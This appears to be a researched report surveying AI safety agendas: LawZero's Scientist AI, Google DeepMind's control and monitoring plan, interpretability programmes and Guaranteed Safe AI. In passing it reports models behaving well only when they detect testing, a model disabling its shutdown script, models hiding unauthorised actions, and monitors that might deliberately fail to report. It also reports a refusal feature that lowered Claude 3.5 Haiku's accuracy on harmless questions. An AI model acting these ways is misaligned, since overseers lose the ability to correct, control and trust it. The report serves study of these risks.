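Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step, where the released prediction influences the direction. To bring the number to 5 from anywhere, a Predictor would have to push it up from below 5 and down from above. A consequence-invariant Predictor cannot do that, because if it pushes up at 3, it must push down at −3, away from 5. It could still steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the team has not analysed.

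A trained Predictor may also break the symmetry by making lopsided errors, so the condition applies to the training process and not to every Predictor it produces. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even this would be hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

#### The main result

The theorem puts an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The designers first name a harm, such as the system escaping human oversight, and set a limit on the extra risk they will accept. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the risk of that harm by more than the limit, compared with a system that never answers.

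The proof sorts possible Predictors into bands by training loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the Bayesian posterior. It then uses two numbers. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C is the most that training can multiply the share within a band. At every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

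For example, if at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that share by no more than 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. The proof is short because the overall chance is an average across the bands, and the chance within each band is at most C × R.

Almost all the difficulty is in showing that C and R are small, and nobody can calculate either directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors, and that R should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors.

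Their example is a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 users, it might have to approve a bad reply on 100 critical turns with each user, or 10,000 times in all. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, 1 in 10^20,000 Predictors would make all of them.

That figure holds only if the errors are independent, an assumption that the theorem does not make and that Bengio and colleagues use only to give a sense of scale. Neural networks often make many errors for the same reason. A Predictor that had learned to treat a gentle tone as a sign of safety could misjudge thousands of replies in the same direction. If one such flaw caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be as high as 1%. The paper's appendix allows for a version of this problem in which dangerous Predictors are not rare because the harmful errors barely affect the training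 loss.

Readers who doubt the claim about C can rely on a simpler result. With enough compute, the Predictor approaches the Bayesian posterior, so the system becomes as safe as one that used the exact posterior. But this result holds only in the limit, and a real training run stops before reaching it.

#### What the argument leaves out

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which presents the work to the public, calls it a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case covers only the danger that the Predictor itself develops hidden goals. It does not cover misuse of an honest Predictor, isolated honest mistakes, or the safety of larger agents built around the Predictor.

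The technical paper also leaves open whether the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard, so an honest Predictor could fail to predict a new kind of weapon. It does not cover attacks through malicious questions or groups of interacting Predictors. It only partly solves the problem of extracting a model's knowledge, because some of the network's internal knowledge may never appear in its written explanations.

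Another gap is that risks can build up across answers. The guardrail checks each answer separately, so Bengio and colleagues have to assume that the total harm from a series of approved answers stays within the limit. If the probability of a catastrophe starts at one in a million and each approved answer raises it by 1% of its current value, it reaches about 2% after 1,000 answers. They suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its answers, but leave the details to future work.

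#### The proposed experiments

The paper describes a test that could refute its claim that R is small. Researchers would train many Predictors from different random starting points, group them by training loss, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many in one group would refute the claim, but finding none would not confirm it, because the search might have missed them.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest testing whether dangerous Predictors can be identified from signals available during training, such as the size of the adjustments to the network. If they can, training could drift towards dangerous Predictors by accident, and C might be large.

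Other tests concern meaning. Researchers could ask the Predictor both whether a claim is true and whether someone would make it, and check that the answers differ when they should. They could also rephrase or translate a question and check whether the probability stays the same. These tests could begin with a small prototype. They may provide the best early evidence available, because the design fails if the Predictor does not distinguish what is true from what people say.

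### What LawZero has built so far

By November 2026, LawZero had published papers but had not released a model or guardrail for others to test. The papers it lists are the 2025 plan, a non-technical overview of the design, and an experiment on existing language models. In the experiment, researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily tell, often without error. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so a model might be able to detect that it is in training, regardless of the text it is given. That would be a problem for any guardrail made from an ordinary language model, because the guardrail could behave differently once training ended.

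The project started with modest resources: $30 million in funding and just over a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* (2025). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian article from November 2026, puts the launch funding at $40 million, but the two figures may differ only because one is in US dollars and the other in Canadian. Be Giant also reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, which would initially be used to guard other AI systems.

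If the demonstration arrives on time, the short-term half of the plan will therefore have taken about two years to produce it. Until then, LawZero's best result is a set of arguments and experiments that other researchers can use but that cannot block a dangerous action. By its own standard of anytime preparedness, the programme would not have been ready for a danger that arrived in 2026.

### Whether the guardrail leads to the long-term system

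The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate aim is a guardrail that attaches to existing models. Saine, who joined LawZero from the Montreal research institute Mila, hopes to build LawZero's methods into the products of companies such as Cohere, and said that "maybe at the end" there would be an entirely new model.

Much of the engineering could carry over, because both versions need a way to turn text into statements with probabilities, a method for generating explanations, and rules for when to block an action. LawZero would also learn from a guardrail in daily use which questions about harm matter in practice, and the guardrail might bring in money and partners.

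The safety argument does not apply to a guardrail made from a commercial model, because the 2026 theorem is about Predictors whose training never depended on the effects of their answers. A commercial model has already been trained to win people's approval, which breaks the theorem's main condition before LawZero begins its own training. Such a guardrail might block harmful actions for years without providing any evidence that C and R are small for a system trained from scratch. In the 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues also treat the two as different systems and expect the full Scientist AI to "replace LLM-based guardrails" (LLM stands for large language model).

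Building the guardrail is therefore an engineering step towards the long-term system, but the assurance each provides is separate. This is compatible with anytime preparedness, which requires only that something useful is ready at each date. However, serving customers of the guardrail could leave LawZero, a small organisation, with less time for the long-term system. That system has no published completion date, and a delay to frontier development would help it only if LawZero spent the extra time working on it.

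### Google DeepMind's plan

Google DeepMind already trains frontier models, so its options differ from LawZero's. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out how the company intends to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They use AGI to mean a system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Like LawZero, they weighed partial methods against principled ones, but they chose mainly partial ones.

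Their choice depends on several assumptions about AI progress. They expect current ways of building AI to continue, and see nothing that would stop such systems from surpassing human ability. They find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, and that AI systems will speed up their own development by automating research. They also assume approximate continuity, meaning that gradual increases in compute and research effort will not produce large, sudden jumps in capabilities.

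Time may be short, so Shah and colleagues want safety methods that developers can apply quickly, and they favour ones that fit the usual way of training models. Because they expect no sudden jumps in capability, they plan for the next few generations of AI and test their methods on each one, without trying to make them work for arbitrarily capable systems.

Google DeepMind's plan concentrates on deliberate misuse and on misalignment, where an AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. To prevent misuse, the company tests whether a model could help cause severe harm and adds safeguards if it could. Testers then try to break the safeguards. Real attackers may put in far more effort than the testers, so the testers get advantages to make up for this, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work.

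Google DeepMind's plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. In the first, developers try to train a model that has the right goals. People struggle to judge the work of an AI more capable than they are, so a human judge might listen to two copies of the model point out flaws in each other's answers. Developers would also look for situations in which the model behaves badly and add them to its training.

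The other line of defence is AI control, in case this training fails. Developers treat the model like an employee who might be a spy, limiting its access and monitoring it constantly. A monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more capable one that uses more. Shah and colleagues warn against using a monitor's verdicts to train the model, since it might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

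Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting assurance is limited. Developers could argue that the models of early 2025 were too weak to cause severe harm even if they tried, but Shah and colleagues expected that argument to stop working soon. They were far from being able to certify a model by understanding how it works. They describe the plan as a research agenda with many unsolved problems, and say that governance matters at least as much as the technical work.

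#### What the plan defers

Shah and colleagues leave several problems for later, including new kinds of risk from superintelligence and the possibility that a system's goals drift over time. They also leave out harms that arise from the interaction of many people and AI systems. Their main plan doesn't include longer research projects, such as the theory of how ideal agents reason and the use of mathematical proof to check AI systems. They think these projects are still worth funding because the research could provide greater safety.

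Google DeepMind justifies waiting by assuming that capabilities will rise smoothly as compute and research effort grow. But it makes no assumption about how fast this will happen in calendar time, so waiting may leave too little time. If AI systems automate research, several generations could pass in a year. Developers would still see each new level of capability before the next, but they might have only weeks to respond.

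Weeks might be enough for parallel work, especially since Shah and colleagues expect AI to do more of the safety research in such a scenario. Serial work would take longer, so the plan's own assumption about acceleration is a reason to begin some of the deferred work now.

LawZero accepts the risk that its strongest method may arrive too late. Google DeepMind's methods are already available, but it accepts that they may be too weak for systems beyond the next few generations. A delay in frontier development would matter more to LawZero, because the assurance it wants depends on finishing a new design. Google DeepMind could use extra months to test and improve its existing methods, but a longer delay would help most if the company or others spent it on the work that its plan sets aside.

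### When layers fail together

Google DeepMind hopes that several imperfect defences will together be strong enough, an approach known as defence in depth. The value of this approach depends on whether the defences fail for the same reasons. If three defences each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail at once 0.1% of the time. If they always fail in the same situations, all three fail at once 10% of the time, so two of them add nothing.

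Real layers are probably somewhere in between. Suppose each still fails 10% of the time, but 2% of the time a single condition defeats all three, such as the AI having learned to look trustworthy, and their other failures are independent. All three then fail together about 2.1% of the time, roughly 20 times as often as if all their failures were independent. A fourth layer of the same kind would lower this only to about 2.0%. A different kind of layer that failed 30% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, would lower it to about 0.6%. The less reliable layer helps much more here because it usually works when the shared condition defeats the others.

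Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask how far existing methods share such weaknesses. They compare seven alignment methods under seven conditions that could make a method fail. Two of the methods have come up already: training on human feedback, and Scientist AI. The others are:

- **AI feedback**, in which another AI rates a model's answers using written principles.
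- **Weak-to-strong training**, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.
- **Debate**, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge.
- **Representation engineering**, in which researchers find and change the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty.
- **Iterated amplification**, in which a person breaks hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the combined results.

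| Condition | Methods that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost or loss of performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, representation engineering | None |
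| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on one narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave widely | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate | None |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate | None |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over safely to new situations | All except Scientist AI | None |

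The methods that need few extra resources and fit current training share almost all their weaknesses. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training fail under the same six conditions, and human feedback fails under five of them. Using all three would therefore give a developer much less protection than three independent methods would. Debate and representation engineering are a better pair because the only failure they clearly share is that good behaviour may not carry over to new situations. Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them, but nobody has shown that debate works in a frontier model.

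These results give reason to worry about Google DeepMind's first line of defence, which relies on feedback and a form of debate. They are less informative about its second line, because Dung and Mai did not analyse monitoring or access limits. Dung and Mai do call such measures promising, since they work so differently from alignment training. Access limits look especially independent, because a model without a server's password cannot log in, whatever its goals are. An AI monitor is less independent if it belongs to the same model family as the agent it watches. Shah and colleagues recognise this danger and say that any safety argument based on monitoring must hold even if the monitor might deliberately fail to report what it sees.

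The same concern applies to LawZero's short-term guardrail. If LawZero builds the guardrail from a frontier model, it will share much of its training with the agents it guards. The long-term Scientist AI would have a different origin, and Dung and Mai find only one condition under which it clearly fails. It is therefore a good candidate for the unusual layer in the calculation above, which was worth adding despite failing 30% of the time.

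The comparison is rough, however. Dung and Mai reached their ratings by reasoning, not experiment, and they call the analysis exploratory. They sometimes contradict their own table, for example by describing extreme capability as a failure condition for Scientist AI in the text but marking it as unclear in the table. Scientist AI may also look better because nobody has built it. Researchers have spent years finding faults in human feedback, and a working Scientist AI would probably have faults that nobody has thought of yet.

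Scientist AI clearly fails if it is much less capable than ordinary models, because companies in a race would then have a strong reason not to use it. Dung and Mai expect this to be the case for the foreseeable future. LawZero says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, meaning that a Predictor gets safer as it gets closer to the Bayesian posterior. That could be true even if a commercial model trained with the same compute were far more useful, so the two claims are partly about different things. The technical paper argues that a Predictor could in principle retain everything an ordinary language model learns from the same data and compute, but Bengio and colleagues have not tested this.

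Using Scientist AI only as a guardrail would reduce the cost, because companies could keep their own models for the main work. But the guardrail would still have to predict the effects of the plans made by the agent it checks, which gets harder as agents improve. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects may be better placed than companies to develop such a system, since they face less competitive pressure. They also recommend keeping some methods in reserve in case conditions change, such as if models begin to resist being shut down. A method can serve as a reserve only if someone has already built and tested it, so Scientist AI would need funding years before any company has to use it.

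## Interpretability: full understanding or useful partial tools

Google DeepMind conceded in its plan that it was far from being able to certify a model by understanding how it works. Mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious branch of interpretability research, set out to provide the understanding that certification would need. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues compared the task to turning a compiled computer program back into human-readable source code (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). They hoped the result would explain known safety problems and perhaps even predict those of future models.

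A developer who fully understood a model could look for a hidden goal the way a programmer looks for a bug, which would make interpretability a principled method. Two leading teams have stopped treating full understanding as their main aim, Google DeepMind's in 2025 and Anthropic's in 2026.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A neural network is made of layers of neurons, simple units that each output a number. The numbers in one layer at one moment are called an activation. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei recounts how researchers first found neurons in image models that responded to one recognisable thing, such as a wheel or a car. When Anthropic's researchers turned to language models in 2021, they found some neurons like this, but the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts.

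They explained the mixture by superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern across many neurons. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) treated superposition as the obstacle researchers had to remove before attempting anything larger.

Suppose a layer uses two neurons to represent three concepts. "Cat" sets the first neuron to 1, "car" sets the second to 1, and "music" sets both to 0.7. If both neurons are at 0.7, we can't tell from them alone whether the text is about music or partly about cats and partly about cars.

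A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to make this choice. It rewrites each activation *x* as a sum of features, where feature *i* has a fixed direction *dᵢ* and a strength *fᵢ* that is never negative. Training looks for directions and strengths that minimise

|*x* − Σ *fᵢdᵢ*|² + λ Σ *fᵢ*.

The left-hand term measures how badly the sum reproduces the activation. The right-hand term penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the example, the autoencoder picks "music" because its total strength is 1, whereas "cat" and "car" at 0.7 each total 1.4. That choice would be wrong if the text were about a cat in a car. The method relies on the assumption that few concepts are active at once.

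Anthropic used the technique to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. One feature responded to hedging or hesitation, and another to genres of music that express discontent. Researchers could also change the model's behaviour by turning features up or down. But Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, in which case 30 million would be about 3% of them.

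### How well the features worked

Researchers can measure what an autoencoder misses by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and running the rest of the model as usual. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that doing this at a single layer usually made a language model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The part that the autoencoders left out therefore matters a lot to the model's predictions, and it could contain a hidden goal. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) notes that people also cannot make sense of every feature an autoencoder does find.

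Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and was disappointed with the results. The researchers had predicted that a classifier built from readable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. The features also worked poorly for removing unwanted knowledge from a model. They were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it knows facts about.

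Features have also explained some specific behaviours well. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the drop to harm-detecting features, which interacted with a refusal feature to draw the model's attention away from the correct answer. Turning down the refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. The researchers found this cause without needing to understand the rest of the model, though they presented the result as preliminary and it concerns one narrow behaviour in an older model.

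### The pragmatic programme

In 2025 the podcast host Wiblin interviewed Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, and reported that Nanda no longer saw a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained that the team would stop trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would instead work backwards from practical safety problems.

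The team mainly argues that researchers easily fool themselves when nothing outside their own theory can prove them wrong. They had spent months lowering the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders without knowing what error would be low enough, or what anyone could do with a lower one. They now start with a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. Then they choose a proxy task, a measurable version of the goal that they can attempt on a current model. A proxy task is good enough if succeeding at it would convince them they had moved closer to the goal. They try the simplest methods first and invent new ones only when those fail.

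Their leading example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model's misbehaviour rate in Anthropic's alignment tests had dropped to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers computed a steering vector from the difference between the model's activations on two prompts chosen to bring out this awareness. When they subtracted the vector from the activations as the model ran, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders, despite years of work on them, did no better than this vector.

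The 8% figure is uncertain because it depends on which steering vector the researchers used. Several others stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not make it blackmail anyone. Subtracting a vector might also cause misbehaviour as a side effect, and Google DeepMind calls ruling this out a core difficulty. The experiment still shows that the original 0% was not good evidence of safety, and that was enough to make it useful in an audit of a real frontier model.

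The simplest method sometimes does not require looking at a model's internals. The team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving a series of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model complied every time. They concluded that evidence from inside a model is not inherently more rigorous than evidence from its behaviour, and that rigour comes from trying to prove an explanation false.

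The team acknowledges that proxy tasks also have a weakness. A lie detector could score perfectly on models that write "I should lie now" and still miss a model that deceives strategically.

The programme also disadvantages serial work. The team wants research to be useful within about ten years, particularly values work that is useful within two to five, and tries to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is promising. A theory that needs three years of thought before it predicts anything would fail that check. In the replies to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for, let alone within ten years. Another commenter answers that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The Google DeepMind team believes that researchers can generally break long projects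 into shorter steps and test each one. It does not want ambitious work to stop, but thinks the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good on practical tasks.

### The ambitious programme

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, defended the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao's main argument is that future AI systems will probably differ a great deal from current ones, so developers need to know why a safety method works to judge which changes to the model would break it. Gao compares working without that knowledge to fixing software by changing settings at random until the fault goes away.

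Gao agrees that a field needs a way to measure its progress, and proposes two kinds of test. To test features, researchers write an explanation of when each one is active, replace the real activations with the ones the explanation predicts, and see whether the model still works as well. To test circuits, which are sets of components that together produce one behaviour, they disable everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour remains.

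These tests are much harder to pass than a proxy task. According to Gao, every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions, so researchers use weaker versions and tighten them as techniques improve. Until some technique scores above zero, the strictest tests can't be used to compare techniques.

There has been progress on the weaker tests. In 2022 researchers mapped the circuit that a small language model used for a simple task, predicting which of two people a sentence would name next. The circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words, with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in all. By late 2025 Gao and colleagues could explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They trained new models with very few connections so that the circuits would be simple from the start. Gao accepts that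 this method cannot scale to frontier models. A realistic next goal is a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

A sceptical commenter on Gao's post questions whether the final goal makes sense. To answer a question about a model with certainty, researchers would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes the answer, and a model contains far too much detail for that. Less certain answers are difficult too, because when researchers disable one component, others may compensate, an effect called self-repair, which makes the disabled component look unimportant.

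Another reply gives what may be the best reason to keep pursuing full understanding. Practical tools lose value as developers use them, because a model trained against a detector may learn to evade it. Full understanding would let developers correct a problem at its cause. The commenter calls the existing ambitious projects promising only in the sense that they could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

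### New evidence that neurons are readable

The ambitious programme gained unexpected support in October 2026, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and much of the field had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, worked on the early research that made the idea influential. That research used an image model whose last layer had almost no readable neurons. He found that ordinary improvements to the model's design, with no change in its size or training data, made 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He thinks a neuron that seems to mix unrelated things usually started with one job and branched out to related ones.

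He also examined a language model with 32 billion parameters. According to *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), about 90% of its neurons seemed to have one main function, and only 2 to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. Sparse autoencoders had mostly found copies of existing neurons. If this is right, researchers spent years building tools to untangle networks that they could have read directly, and those tools' poor results are weak evidence about whether full understanding is possible.

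Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. testingthewaters asks which texts Goodfire used, because a neuron with one clear function in ordinary text might do something else when the input is gibberish, an attempt to trick the model, or a pattern absent from the model's training data. Safety researchers care most about unusual inputs like these. Even a complete list of what each neuron does would not explain how millions of them work together.

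In an early test of practical value, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and the neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model. The idea has also attracted commercial interest. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

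### Amodei's target for 2027

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years it would become an "MRI for AI", a scan that diagnoses problems even in very advanced models. He worried that this would be too late, since he thought AI equivalent to a country of geniuses could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

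He suggested that the US could use export controls on chips to gain a lead of one or two years over China, then use part of that time for interpretability. By his own dates, that lead could be too short. If powerful AI arrived at the end of 2027, the scan would be ready more than two years later if it took five years to develop, and more than seven years later if it took ten.

By December 2026, Anthropic had tools that detect some problems, but its published results did not show that they reliably detect most problems. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the most striking of these tools, the natural language autoencoder, in May. One copy of a model describes an activation in plain words, and another copy tries to rebuild it from the description. Training rewards the pair when the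 rebuilt activation is close to the original. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

This training does not directly reward true descriptions. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the describing model can make up thoughts the other model never had, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods.

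A claim to find "most problems" is also hard to test, because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Researchers can instead plant problems in a model and ask other researchers, or AI agents, to find them. In one such test, agents with natural language autoencoders did better than agents without them. But if auditors found 15 of 20 planted problems, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate would run from about 51% to 91%, so they could only just claim to find most problems of that type. Problems that arise on their own in training may be harder to find than planted ones.

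### Anthropic's change of priorities

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus over the past year. Its main project had been to break models down into readable components and describe how these interact. The team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words, and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and how their training carries over to new situations.

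Two of the reasons concern how models changed in 2026. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the loss of monitorability that OpenAI reported in its own models is a concern for Claude too. Models also carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To explain such an incident, investigators need to know what the model was "thinking", which its written reasoning may not show.

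Some of the team's tools are now designed specifically for this. The Jacobian lens reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its computation, before it has written anything. In October, *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) described a new version that more reliably picks up the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

Anthropic's reasons partly differ from Google DeepMind's. The Google DeepMind team moved away from seeking full understanding because progress had been disappointing. Lindsey puts more weight on an urgent need, because the easy method of reading what models write is getting worse just as models cause more incidents. That need would exist even if Cammarata were right about neurons.

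### When partial tools are good enough

Partial tools are much better at finding problems than at ruling them out. If a tool indicates that a model has a hidden goal, researchers can check this in other ways, and they lose only some time if it is wrong. If the tool finds nothing, they need to know how much it misses. An autoencoder that captures 3% of a model's concepts might still expose a dangerous one, but finding none would be very weak evidence that the model has none. The field can therefore accept partial tools early for audits and investigations, where a single confirmed finding is useful, but it should not accept them as proof that a model is safe, however often they have worked.

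Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's decisions make sense on these terms, because both companies have to decide every few months whether to release a model, and full understanding will not be ready for the next decision. This does not mean everyone should follow them, because Google DeepMind's advice was about where one more researcher would do the most good, which depends on where others already work. Now that two large teams are doing practical work, the case for adding the next researcher to the ambitious programme is stronger than it was in 2025. The ambitious programme would also gain more from a slowdown, since much of its work has to be done in sequence and its tools are years from use on a frontier model.

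Before giving up on full understanding, researchers should also check whether the aim itself has failed or only one route to it. Sparse autoencoders were one such route, and their failures are evidence against the whole aim only if superposition is real and there is no easier route. Repeating Cammarata's analysis on unusual inputs and on frontier models would test this with little effort, and the result would matter to both programmes.

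## Guaranteed Safe AI: safety by proof, in graded steps

Even if researchers cannot fully understand a model, they may be able to prove that the system around it is safe. Engineers already use formal verification for some ordinary software. They state mathematically what a program must do, then prove that it does so for every possible input. Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of research agendas that would extend this method to AI systems acting in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines the family and includes an early version of Scientist AI in it.

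They argue that tests alone cannot give high confidence that a system is safe, because testers can miss a serious fault however long they look. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They use bridges to show what theory can add. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers better understood why bridges stand up.

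### The three parts of a guarantee

A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the AI, or each of its outputs, against the specification and produces evidence that other people can audit.

The world model, specification and verifier together produce a quantitative safety guarantee, which can vary in strength. In the best case, the verifier proves that the AI can never violate the specification if the world model is right. It may instead prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The weakest acceptable result is an estimate that would become a reliable limit if the computation ran forever. The AI can remain a black box in all of these cases.

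The world model has to represent ignorance as well as risk. Engineers may know how likely a sensor is to fail, but have no sensible probability for what a stranger will do next. In the stranger's case, the world model can specify a range of possible behaviour, and the verifier must show that the system is safe for everything in that range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way, since nobody can write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and accurate.

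### A worked example: the water tank

Suppose an AI controls the pump that fills a town's water tank, and the tank overflows at 1,000 centimetres. The specification is then that the water level must never exceed that height.

In the world model, the AI chooses how much the pump adds each minute, from 0 to 2 centimetres, and the town uses between 0 and 3. The level sensor is off by at most 5 centimetres.

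A small program called a gatekeeper stands between the AI and the pump. Each minute it adds up the sensor reading, 5 centimetres for possible error, and the number of centimetres the AI proposes to add. If the total is at most 1,000, the AI may go ahead. Otherwise the gatekeeper turns the pump off for that minute. At a reading of 994, for example, the AI may add 1 centimetre but not 2.

The certificate is a short proof:

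1. The level starts at or below 1,000.
2. If the reading is *m* and the gatekeeper approves an amount *u*, the new level is at most *m* + 5 + *u*, which is at most 1,000.
3. If the gatekeeper turns the pump off, the level cannot rise, so it stays at or below 1,000.

Every minute falls under step 2 or step 3, so the tank never overflows. The proof doesn't depend on any facts about the AI, so it holds even if the AI is incompetent or hostile.

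The guarantee depends on the world model. If the tank has no lid, heavy rain can raise the level while the pump is off. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proven specification holds for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million per minute, the guaranteed probability is 99.86% for a day but only 59% for a year. To promise 99.9% for a year, the engineers would need evidence that their model fails no more than about once in 1,000 years. That evidence has to come from weather records and sensor tests, because a proof can't supply it.

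Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want every such system to have a monitor that checks for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup that can take over. Operators could also approve the AI for a limited period and verify it again before approving it for another.

The specification has a gap too. An AI that never runs the pump satisfies it perfectly, and the town runs out of water.

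### The graded lists

For each of the three parts, Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The rankings therefore measure assurance, which the readiness scale does not measure. A number in one column does not correspond to the same number in another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
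| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, compared with ones that people made | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests that software varies at random |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics | Formal logic that relies on neural networks to recognise some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failure |
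| 5 | None needed; the specification holds in every possible world | Parts that AI wrote and people audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what a finite search has missed |
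| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for a person to check |

If water engineers have audited the model of the tank, the tank example is at level 3 for its world model and specification, and level 10 for its verifier. A current chatbot is much lower. On an illustrative grading, Claude has no explicit world model, its specification is a constitution in ordinary language (level 2), and its tests reach about level 4 for verification.

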